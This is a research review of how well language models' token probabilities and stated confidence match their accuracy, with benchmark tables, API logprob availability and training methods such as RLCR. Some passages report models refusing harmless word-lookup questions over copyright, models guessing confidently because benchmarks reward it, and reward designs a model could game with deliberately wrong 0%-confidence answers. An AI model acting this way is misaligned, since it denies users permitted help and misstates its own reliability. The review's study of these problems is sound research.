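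Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Models below a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as the largest, and calibration did not improve with accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size on multiple-choice questions. Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation does not depend on size, because a small model that gets few answers right can still predict the distribution of its own answers.

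They also tested the proposed cause more directly. They trained a small adapter on each of five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to predict the distribution of the model's own final answers from the question alone. This requires no answer key. On grade-school maths, models whose adapters predicted this distribution well tended to be better calibrated. The correlation supports the explanation, but some of it may reflect other differences between short answers and step-by-step ones.

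This kind of calibration is relative to the model's training text. If most documents repeat a myth, assigning it a high probability lowers the log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect their result to fail on TruthfulQA, a dataset built from common misconceptions, though they did not test it. Their result also concerns averages over a dataset, so a base model could be overconfident about medieval history and underconfident about geography and still look calibrated on trivia as a whole.

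### What post-training changes

After post-training, the expected calibration error of GPT-4 on the same kind of exam questions was 0.074, about ten times that of the base model. Reinforcement learning gives a clear reason to expect such a change. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the first is right with probability 0.7. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that gives the first answer with probability q earns an average of

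0.7q + 0.3(1 − q)

The expected reward is highest at q = 1, where the model always gives the likelier answer, whereas log loss would have kept q at 0.7. Most training recipes also subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, which stops q short of 1. With a weight of 0.2 on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, the best q is 0.95, even though the preferred answer is still right only 70% of the time.

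Under the same penalty, an original confidence of 0.6 becomes 0.80 and one of 0.9 becomes 0.998. The order of the confidences is unchanged, so temperature scaling can correct most of the distortion. A temperature of 3 returns the three confidences to 0.61, 0.72 and 0.89. Real reward models score what people like as well as what is correct, so the distortion need not be this regular. Still, Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected their models' calibration after reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues reported that chat models' probabilities on multiple-choice questions were miscalibrated but still helped to predict which answers were correct.

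The effect of post-training on calibration depends on the method. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and that fine-tuned version after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour answers people preferred over those they rejected. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. Unlike DPO, fine-tuning on example answers still minimises log loss. Three related models are a small sample, but the wider comparison is consistent with this result, since many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated and most of those were overconfident.

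Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that the conversational format contributes. They cite experiments in which instruction-tuned models assigned significantly higher confidence to an answer presented as their own than to the same answer presented as the user's. They also point to benchmark incentives. Most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so developers who train for a high score reward guessing.

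### Reasoning before the answer

Step-by-step reasoning also disturbed calibration, even in base models without post-training. On the two maths datasets, base models that were calibrated when they answered immediately became underconfident when they reasoned first. Suppose 30 of 50 attempts at a problem arrive at 12, and the other 20 contain slips that lead to various wrong numbers. The semantic confidence is 0.6, but the most common answer to problems like this was almost always right.

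This fits the proposed explanation. A model that cannot predict its answer before working through the problem cannot adjust its first tokens to make that answer more or less likely. Reasoning is useful because it produces answers the model couldn't have given immediately, and those are the answers it is least able to predict.

Post-trained models that reasoned before answering were underconfident on grade-school problems and overconfident on harder ones. A temperature fitted on the easy problems would therefore make the models even more overconfident on the hard ones, so fitting a temperature, which works for multiple-choice questions, is unlikely to be enough here.

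Anyone who reads the probability of the answer token directly, instead of sampling, has a different problem. That probability depends on everything the model has already written. Suppose 60% of a model's attempts reach the line "so x = 12" and 40% reach "so x = 15", and the final answer then repeats the line with probability 0.99. Whichever attempt the user happens to see, the answer token has a probability of 0.99. The model's overall probability for 12 is

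0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 ≈ 0.60

assuming the remaining 0.01 goes to the other number. The doubt was in the choice of reasoning, and the last token indicates only whether the answer follows from what came before.

### Long answers

Token probabilities are hard to interpret for longer outputs, even when the model does no reasoning. The probability of an output is the product of its token probabilities, so it falls with length. A 100-token answer in which every token has a probability of 95% has a total probability of only 0.6%, mostly because there are many ways to phrase a paragraph.

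The usual correction, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also describe, is to take the T-th root of the product, where T is the number of tokens. For this answer it gives 0.95. But an answer with 99 tokens at a probability of 1 and a single date token at 0.01 scores slightly higher, at 0.955, although the date is very probably wrong. The root averages the uncertainty over the whole text, and the result is no longer the probability of any event.

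Grouping answers by meaning does not help much either when each answer is a page long. Two biographies may agree on nine facts and differ on the tenth, so they neither mean the same thing nor contradict each other entirely. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider how to define both confidence and correctness for such outputs an open research problem. They list only multiple-choice questions, short answers, maths and code as tasks where the existing metrics already work.

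### Missing calibration results

Even for those tasks, developers have mostly stopped publishing the measurement. In their September 2026 review, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense name the GPT-4 report as an exception that later releases did not follow. The measurement is also missing for models whose weights anyone can download, such as DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 and OLMo 3. The researchers describe their review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

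Outsiders can measure the calibration of a downloadable model because they can read all of its probabilities. For a commercial model, they depend on what the developer's API returns.

### Which APIs still return logprobs

APIs that return token probabilities give their logarithms, called logprobs. The table shows what the leading companies offered in late 2026.

| Models | Logprobs |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | No |
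| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Apparently yes, with reasoning off |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | Yes, with reasoning off |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | No |
| Gemini 3 series | No |
| Claude | Never offered |

The entries for the newest OpenAI models come from the company's guides as of 25 November 2026. *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to omit logprobs from requests to both models. *Using GPT-6* excludes logprobs whenever reasoning is on, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no setting to turn reasoning off. The three other models in that family do, and the wording of the rule implies that they return logprobs with it off, though OpenAI does not explicitly promise this.

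Whether OpenAI provides logprobs for a GPT-5 model depends on the version and the reasoning setting. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, in a copy from 5 September 2026, lists logprobs as supported on GPT-5.2 when the reasoning effort is "none", which is that model's default. According to the same page, requesting logprobs from GPT-5.1 produces an error only when reasoning is on. The original GPT-5 and its two smaller versions also produce an error. An article that the technology publisher O'Reilly reprinted from a newsletter says that OpenAI provides no logprobs for GPT-5 models, which is true of those three models but not of GPT-5.2.

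Users' tests agree with the official guide, although the feature was unreliable. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user got logprobs for the chosen tokens from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. Requests for two or more alternative tokens per position caused server errors on every model except GPT-5.1, though another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4.

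Google introduced logprobs late and soon withdrew them. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced them for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, on 16 July 2025. Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later reported that logprobs had worked on preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1 and then stopped. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug. A reply, apparently from Google staff, said that the API was working as intended and that logprobs "are no longer returned for 3.X models". The reply does not cover what Google decided for Gemini 4. Google Cloud's general API reference, *Generate content with the Gemini API*, does not settle this either, because in September 2026 it still listed the logprobs fields without limiting them to particular models.

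For Anthropic, the source is the O'Reilly article, according to which the company has never provided logprobs.

### The dispute over withholding them

The main argument for withholding logprobs is that they help competitors distil a stronger model into a cheaper one. Suppose the stronger model gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. A competitor who sees only text would need about 50 samples to estimate the first probability to within about 0.07, but with logprobs they would get both probabilities from a single request. According to the O'Reilly article, each example contains less information without logprobs, so distillation takes longer.

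The article accepts that the risk is real but argues that companies are using it to justify removing a tool that developers need. Logprobs are among the most useful signs of a model's confidence, and returning them takes almost no extra computation, since the model already computes them for every token. The need is greatest in fields such as medicine and law, where developers must decide which answers a person should check. The article also warns that companies may lose customers to open models, which give developers full access to logprobs.

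Both sides have a point, and releasing only some of the probabilities might address much of what each wants. A competitor gains most from the probabilities of the alternatives, whereas a developer who wants to flag doubtful answers can often manage with the probability of the token the model chose. That would not be enough for sorting documents into many categories, which requires a probability for each category. It would also help little with models that reason before answering, unless the company included the logprobs of the reasoning, because the answer token alone is often nearly certain.

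Withdrawing logprobs can leave a small application without its only confidence score. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer on OpenAI's forum asked whether logprobs would return and, if not, what else could be used to score confidence. A developer can instead sample answers to the same question repeatedly, as Nakkiran and colleagues did, but generating 50 answers costs about 50 times as much as generating one. Asking the model how confident it is costs far less.

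## Confidence stated in words

The usual way to get a model's stated confidence is to prompt it for an answer and a number from 0 to 100. The literature calls this number verbalized confidence. The method works with any chatbot, requires no access to the model's probabilities and adds only a few tokens to the answer.

If a model answers "Paris" and adds "90% confident", the 90% refers to the claim, whatever its wording, so nobody has to add up the probabilities of all the ways to write it. But the "90" is also generated text. In pretraining, log loss trains the model to predict the number a writer put at that point in a document, which reflected how sure the writer was or wanted to sound. Nothing in pretraining compares the model's stated confidence with its own error rate. The reason token probabilities are often calibrated therefore doesn't apply to stated confidence.

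### From GPT-3 to the first chatbots

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) were apparently the first to show that a model could learn to state calibrated confidence in its own answers. They expected GPT-3 to need training for this because its abilities differ so much from people's. For example, it outperformed most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse at multiplying three small numbers. They fine-tuned it on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions, each paired with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence equal to its accuracy on that type of question.

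Lin, Hilton and Evans then tested the model on other kinds of arithmetic, where its skill at stating confidence transferred only in part. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, better than the answer's token probability (0.374) and a constant forecast chosen on the training questions (0.341). On multiplication and division, stated confidence scored 0.155, about the same as the constant forecast (0.153) and worse than token probability (0.104). The researchers thought reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule would be more principled, but they used supervised fine-tuning because it was easier to do through OpenAI's API.

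A year later, in *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked chatbots to state their confidence, without training them further. They compared the stated confidence with the share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the most common one. The table gives GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) on trivia, science exam questions (SciQ) and common misconceptions.

| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
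|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated, with one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated, with four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Asking the model for four guesses, each with a probability, helped most on the two harder datasets. Tian and colleagues took the idea from psychology research showing that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. Asking the model to reason step by step before stating its confidence did not help. The gain from stated confidence was mostly that the probabilities matched accuracy more closely. On trivia and science questions, stated confidence ranked GPT-4's answers from most to least reliable about as well as agreement among sampled answers did. It ranked them clearly better only on questions about common misconceptions.

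Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) reported less encouraging results in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, which tested five models, including GPT-4, on reasoning, law and ethics questions. The stated confidence values were mostly multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%, but accuracy was much lower. Better prompts reduced the calibration error, but it remained difficult to tell right answers from wrong ones by their stated confidence. In one comparison, methods that used only the model's text had an AUROC of 0.522 and methods that used its internal probabilities had an AUROC of 0.605, neither far above the chance level of 0.5.

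The two results are compatible because stated confidence can be better than another overconfident measure, as Tian's team found, and still be poor. GPT-4's error of 0.350 on misconceptions, for example, was large. Xiong and colleagues also found that calibration and ranking improved in more capable models, which leaves open how well later models perform.

### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each. One of the researchers wrote all the questions by hand, and the team keeps them private so that they do not end up in training data. There are 50 of each kind:

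- spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in the bottom
- calculations in which one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong option
- word lookup, such as the fifth word of a chapter of a Harry Potter book
- "unknowable" questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day

In the prompt, 25 meant guessing at random among the four options. One human volunteer took the same test, with internet access and one minute per question. The last column below is calculated from the accuracy a. It gives the Brier score, a(1 − a), that a model would have if it always stated its own average accuracy.

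| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.091 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
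| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
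| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Someone who guessed every answer at random and stated 25% confidence each time would score 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 on average. Five models did worse, but the comparison is harsh on them because outcomes that occur 25% of the time are easier to forecast than outcomes that occur 60% of the time. Compared with the constant in the last column, only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were about level.

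ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also reflects accuracy and discrimination. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied at 0.103 for different reasons. Gemini answered more questions correctly, so even a constant would have given it 0.143. Claude's stated confidence improved on its constant by 0.079, about twice Gemini's 0.040. The human's improved on the constant by 0.103, more than any model's did. The two leading models' advantage over the human in the Brier score itself is only 0.002, less than the variation between runs, and one volunteer says little about people in general.

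Within each generation, the larger model had the better Brier score. More reasoning probably helped GPT-5 up to a point, though the difference between standard and high effort is within the variation between runs. Models often refused word-lookup questions, citing copyright, and the researchers scored each refusal as a random guess at 25%. On the unknowable questions, the better models usually stated 25% confidence but were right far more often, which suggests that the answer options contained clues to the correct answer.

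Claude Opus 4.6 used the full range of confidence values, and its answers were more often right when it stated higher confidence. That looks like progress since 2023, when the models' values rarely fell below 80%, but the lower values may partly reflect the unknowable questions in this test. All 15 models tested are older than those leading companies offered in late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, so these scores do not describe the best current models.

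### Where the number comes from

A model might produce its stated confidence by copying a typical human phrase, reading off its token probabilities or evaluating the answer in some other way. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated this by altering a model's activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer. They found that the model gathers information from the answer's tokens, stores it at the first position after the answer and retrieves it when it writes the confidence. The stored information explained much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not. The model therefore seems to evaluate its answer first and then base its stated confidence on that evaluation.

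A model's stated confidence can be inaccurate. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) compared stated confidence with information about accuracy in the model's activations. They used linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of activations. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, one probe predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and another predicted the confidence it would state. On new questions, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation and the second up to 85%. The two sets of weights were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer (0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction).

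Perpendicular weights do not prove that two signals are unrelated. If two units always have the same activation, a probe that reads only the first and one that reads only the second have perpendicular weights but identical outputs. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity, and found average angles of 76° to 80°, close to the 79° between random sets. A probe could also predict accuracy fairly well on questions for which the model's stated confidence was badly calibrated, which is more practical evidence that the two signals differ.

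Miao and Ungar also took the difference between the model's average activations at high and low confidence, and compared it with the difference between those at high and low accuracy. The two differences pointed in somewhat similar directions when the prompt asked only for a confidence (a cosine of up to 0.26), but in opposing directions when it also asked for a solution (as low as −0.63). They call this "reasoning contamination", which is a little misleading because the request to do both tasks was enough to cause the change. Their prompt asked for the confidence first, and they read the activations before the model had written any reasoning.

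Researchers steered the model to test whether the confidence direction affects its output. They averaged the activations from prompts that led to high stated confidence, subtracted the average from prompts that led to low confidence on the same question, and added a multiple of this difference to the model's activations as it wrote. On competition maths problems, changing the multiple from −0.75 to 0.75 raised Mistral 7B's mean stated confidence from 23% to 99%.

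They then used the accuracy probe to choose how much to steer the model on each question, to make its stated confidence match the predicted accuracy. On the same kind of maths problems, this reduced the ECE from 14.9% to 3.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 35.1% to 3.3% for Mistral and from 36.0% to 10.7% for Qwen. The accuracy estimate comes from the probe, which was trained on questions with known answers, and steering only makes the model's text match that estimate. A developer able to edit activations could show users the probe's prediction directly. The experiment is better evidence that the activations contain information about accuracy than that steering is the best way to use it, and it covered only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

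Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found a similar gap in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. The model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, while the best probe on its activations reached 0.837. Cacioli tried to close the gap by fine-tuning the model to state what fraction of ten sampled answers were correct. To avoid training the model on mistakes, the preregistered plan kept only the questions whose most common sampled answer was correct. This removed nearly all the low-confidence examples, and the AUROC fell to 0.509.

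In an exploratory test, Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.774, meaning that stated confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. But the model now stated either 5% or 95% almost every time, and its accuracy on trivia fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. It was also still overconfident in the answers it gave at 95%, which were right 77% of the time.

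### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep stating falsehoods confidently because benchmarks reward guessing. If a benchmark penalizes a wrong answer no more than "I don't know", a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the rest correctly. It scores 60 points if it abstains on the other 40, and 70 on average if it guesses. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

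They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.5, a wrong answer costs one point, so guessing in the example would lower the average score from 60 to 40. At t = 0.9 it costs nine. They want existing benchmarks to adopt the rule, because a separate test of hallucination would carry little weight against many popular tests that reward guessing.

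Kalai and colleagues argue that errors begin earlier, in pretraining. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern the model could learn, and a calibrated model that fits the text well will still produce dates. A model could avoid all such errors by saying "I don't know", but the scoring of later tests favors guessing.

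### Rewarding honest confidence

A threshold elicits only a decision to answer or abstain. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) reward a stated probability directly, which is the approach that Lin, Hilton and Evans had thought more principled. Their method is RLCR, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers, analyses what might be wrong and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. With z = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

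R = z − (q − z)²

The first term rewards a correct answer, and the second subtracts the Brier score. The first term does not depend on the stated confidence q, and the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so the expected reward is highest when q equals p, the true probability that the answer is correct. That maximum is p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model also earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. A model that states 80% and is right 80% of the time earns 0.64 on average, while one that states 60% and is right 60% of the time earns 0.36.

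Both terms are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier score with log loss also fails, although log loss is a proper scoring rule. A model that honestly states a confidence of p would then have an expected reward of p minus the entropy of a coin with bias p. For an answer with a 50% chance of being right, that is 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a reward of zero. The wrong answer has the higher expected reward whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Giving more weight to correctness lowers this threshold but never removes it, because log loss has no upper bound.

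Training with the RLCR reward amounts to training with Kalai's threshold rule for every threshold at once. If the points in Kalai's rule are multiplied by 1 − t, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. If the model answers whenever q exceeds t, its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is q − q²/2 for a right answer and −q²/2 for a wrong one. The RLCR reward is exactly twice this, 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.

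Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that many answers were uncertain. They tested it on HotpotQA and on six datasets it had not been trained on, which covered trivia, maths, science and common sense. The classifier in the table is a second language model that they trained to judge the answers of the model trained only for correctness.

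| Method | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Unfamiliar ECE | Unfamiliar AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward plus classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained only for correctness was wrong on 37% of HotpotQA questions and 46% of the unfamiliar ones. Those figures equal its expected calibration errors (ECE), as they would if it stated 100% confidence every time. The RLCR model was nearly as accurate on HotpotQA (62.1% against 63.0%) and slightly more accurate on the unfamiliar questions. The reward mattered more than the written analysis. Prompting the correctness-trained model to analyse its doubts lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model reached 0.09 without analysis.

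Training on maths produced a more mixed result. RLCR reduced the ECE on maths from 0.26 to 0.10, but the separate classifier matched that and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On unfamiliar datasets, RLCR's ECE was 0.25. When asked the same unfamiliar question repeatedly, the RLCR models also sometimes gave mutually exclusive answers whose confidences added up to more than 100%.

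Because the reward depends only on the probability of being right, even perfect training of this kind would not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

### Reasoning models and the values they never try

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues identified a reason such training may fall short. They sampled answers to maths problems from three open reasoning models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 50%, even though many of the answers were wrong.

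Reinforcement learning can only reward values that the model tries. Suppose the model chooses among confidence values c₁, c₂ and so on, with probabilities πᵢ from a softmax over logits ηᵢ. If uᵢ is the expected reward for stating cᵢ and J is the average reward, the slope that training follows is

∂J/∂ηᵢ = πᵢ(uᵢ − J)

If the model states a confidence value only once in a thousand answers, the slope for that value is at most 0.001 in these units, however good the value would be, because rewards differ by at most 1. In one RLCR run, Qwen3-8B mostly shifted its answers among a few confidence values it already used. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard maths benchmark than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

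Wang and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model to use the whole range of confidence values before reinforcement learning begins, a step they call CalibSFT. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 40% of the answers to a question are right, the right ones get a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2, so the targets still average 0.4 across all the answers. They then train on equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learns low confidence from wrong answers but does not learn to imitate their reasoning. This addresses the problem that Cacioli's filter was meant to solve, while keeping the low targets.

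The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B after training on maths, averaged over eight maths benchmarks and eight unfamiliar ones covering trivia, reading and general reasoning.

| Training | Maths ECE | Maths AUROC | Unfamiliar ECE | Unfamiliar AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
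| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

CalibSFT alone made the model worse at ranking its answers on unfamiliar questions, although the model's calibration improved. Following it with RLCR gave the best result in every column. Wang and colleagues found the same benefit with four other reinforcement learning methods that reward calibration, and average accuracy rose slightly. But on unfamiliar questions, the ECE remained at 0.17 or higher for all five methods, so a user who asks about something far from the training questions still can't assume the stated percentage is accurate.

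## What the older methods guaranteed and what was lost

Token probabilities and stated confidence can both be badly wrong on questions unlike those a model was trained on. Supporters of the older methods often say they have a firmer basis. Papamarkou and colleagues, for example, write that Bayesian deep learning allows "a principled handling of uncertainty". What was lost in the move away from these methods depends on what that basis supported.

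The table sorts the claimed losses into theorems, empirical regularities and capabilities. A theorem's guarantee applies only when its stated assumptions hold. An empirical regularity is a pattern seen in tests that may not hold elsewhere. A capability is something a user can do with a method's output, such as choosing which example to label next.

| Claimed loss | What it was |
|---|---|
| A 95% credible set contains the truth 95% of the time | A theorem whose conditions neural networks don't meet |
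| Uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate | A theorem about exact posteriors in standard models, not about Monte Carlo dropout |
| Averaging over networks predicts better than one of them | An empirical regularity, with exceptions |
| Ensembles stay better calibrated under distribution shift | An empirical regularity |
| Users can separate ignorance from chance and choose what to learn next | A capability, which the most popular methods provided poorly |

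### The coverage theorem

A credible set is a set of values to which the posterior gives a chosen probability, such as 95%. Suppose that nature draws the true weights w from the prior and then generates the data D from a network with those weights. Let C(D) be a 95% credible set computed from the data. By construction, it has a 95% chance of containing w whatever the data turn out to be, so it also does on average:

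Pr(w ∈ C(D)) = E[Pr(w ∈ C(D) | D)] = 0.95

This holds for any amount of data and any model, however complicated. By the same reasoning, the predictions are calibrated, meaning that outcomes the Bayesian average gives a 70% probability occur 70% of the time.

The theorem guarantees coverage only on average over the population that the prior describes, so the guarantee is only as good as the prior. Suppose a coin's probability of heads, its bias, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Before any flips, the interval from 0.025 to 0.975 is a 95% credible set. It contains the bias of 95% of such coins, but it is always wrong for a coin with a bias of 0.99.

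In simple models, more data reduce this dependence. According to the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, if a model is correct, smooth and has a fixed number of parameters, its 95% credible sets eventually cover the true value about 95% of the time, whatever that value is. The prior then hardly matters, as long as it gives some probability to values near the truth.

### When the model is wrong

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) showed in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* that when the model is misspecified, the posterior still concentrates on the parameter value whose predictions are closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. But the posterior's width is wrong, because it depends on the model's assumptions about noise, while the actual error of the estimate depends on the real noise.

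In their example, a statistician estimates a mean from n measurements, assuming the noise has a standard deviation of 1 when it is really σ. The 95% credible interval extends 1.96/√n on either side of the estimate, but the estimate's standard error is σ/√n, so the interval's actual coverage is 2Φ(1.96/σ) − 1, where Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function.

| True σ | Actual coverage of a "95%" interval |
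|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.99% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 5 | 30% |
| 10 | 16% |

The number of measurements cancels out, so collecting more data narrows the interval but does not change how often it misses. *Variational bagging* (2025) repeats the general point that credible sets from a wrong model are not expected to have valid coverage, even with unlimited data.

Neural networks fall outside even this theory. Kleijn and van der Vaart assume a single best parameter value, but a network has many equally good ones, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights without changing any prediction. Their example is therefore more useful as a warning that a network's coverage may be off than as a way to calculate by how much.

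Traditional Bayesian inference assumes that the model is right, the prior expresses real beliefs, and the computation is feasible. The statistician Jeremias Knoblauch listed these assumptions at a 2024 seminar on Bayesian methods, which Fortuin, Khan and colleagues describe in *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI*. All three assumptions are doubtful for deep networks. For example, researchers choose Gaussian priors on weights mainly for convenience, and few could say what they believe about the value of one weight among millions.

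### Cold posteriors

If the model and the prior were right, no other use of the data would predict better on average than the exact posterior. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that other distributions did predict better. They sampled networks from

p(w|D)^(1/T)

rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. T = 1 gives the Bayesian posterior, and a lower T gives a "cold" posterior, which concentrates on the best-fitting weights. With T = 0.1, the effect is the same as counting every training example ten times and raising the prior to the tenth power. A Gaussian posterior with a standard deviation of 0.5 would narrow to 0.16. (This is not the temperature scaling described earlier, which adjusts a trained network's logits.)

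For a 20-layer classifier on CIFAR-10, averaging over the posterior at T = 1 gave worse predictions than a single conventionally trained network. Lowering T below 0.1 improved accuracy and log loss, and the average still beat the single network at T = 0.0001. On a dataset of film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues searched the literature and found that many papers had already used cold posteriors (T < 1), in one case because of a programming mistake. They knew of no published work in which Bayesian deep learning performed well at T = 1.

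They then generated artificial data from small networks drawn from the prior, so that the assumptions were true by construction. On this data, T = 1 worked best, as the theory requires. The poor results on real data therefore suggest that an assumption fails there, or that the sampling becomes inaccurate in larger networks. They mostly suspected the prior. When they drew 20-layer networks from it, each network put most of its probability on the same few categories for every image, which is implausible for an image classifier. Changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect.

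Other researchers blamed the likelihood. Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, noted that the makers of standard image datasets select their pictures carefully. Suppose they keep a picture only if three labellers independently agree on its label. If a network gives that label a probability of 0.9, the probability that all three labellers choose it is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. The correct likelihood is then the cube of the usual one, which is equivalent to counting each example three times.

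A related explanation is that the usual likelihood overstates the noise in the labels. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) illustrates this with 100 categories. If every set of category probabilities is equally likely beforehand, one label raises the expected probability of its category from 1/100 to only 2/101, or about 2%. Someone who knows the labels are nearly always right should be much more confident. Counting the label k times raises the probability to (1 + k)/(100 + k), which is about 50% for k = 100 and 90% for k = 900.

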